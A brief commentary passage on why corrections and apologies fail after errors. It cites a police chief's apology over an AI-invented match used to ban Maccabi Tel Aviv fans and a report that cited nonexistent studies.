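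An apology works best when its facts are right the first time. The Independent's *Police chief blames AI for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* quotes Guildford's "profound apology", which came after two wrong explanations. Those explanations did more damage than the invented match. In 2025, the White House described nonexistent studies cited in a report on children's health as "formatting issues" and replaced the file within hours, which fixed the references but gave readers no reason to trust the rest of the report.

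A correction cannot make the recipient forget what it has read. If a draft reveals that Arden would give up inspections, Belmar will negotiate with that in mind whatever the replacement note contains. A correction can also come too late to affect events. Aston Villa played Maccabi on 6 November with no away fans in the ground, more than two months before Guildford told MPs where the West Ham match had come from.
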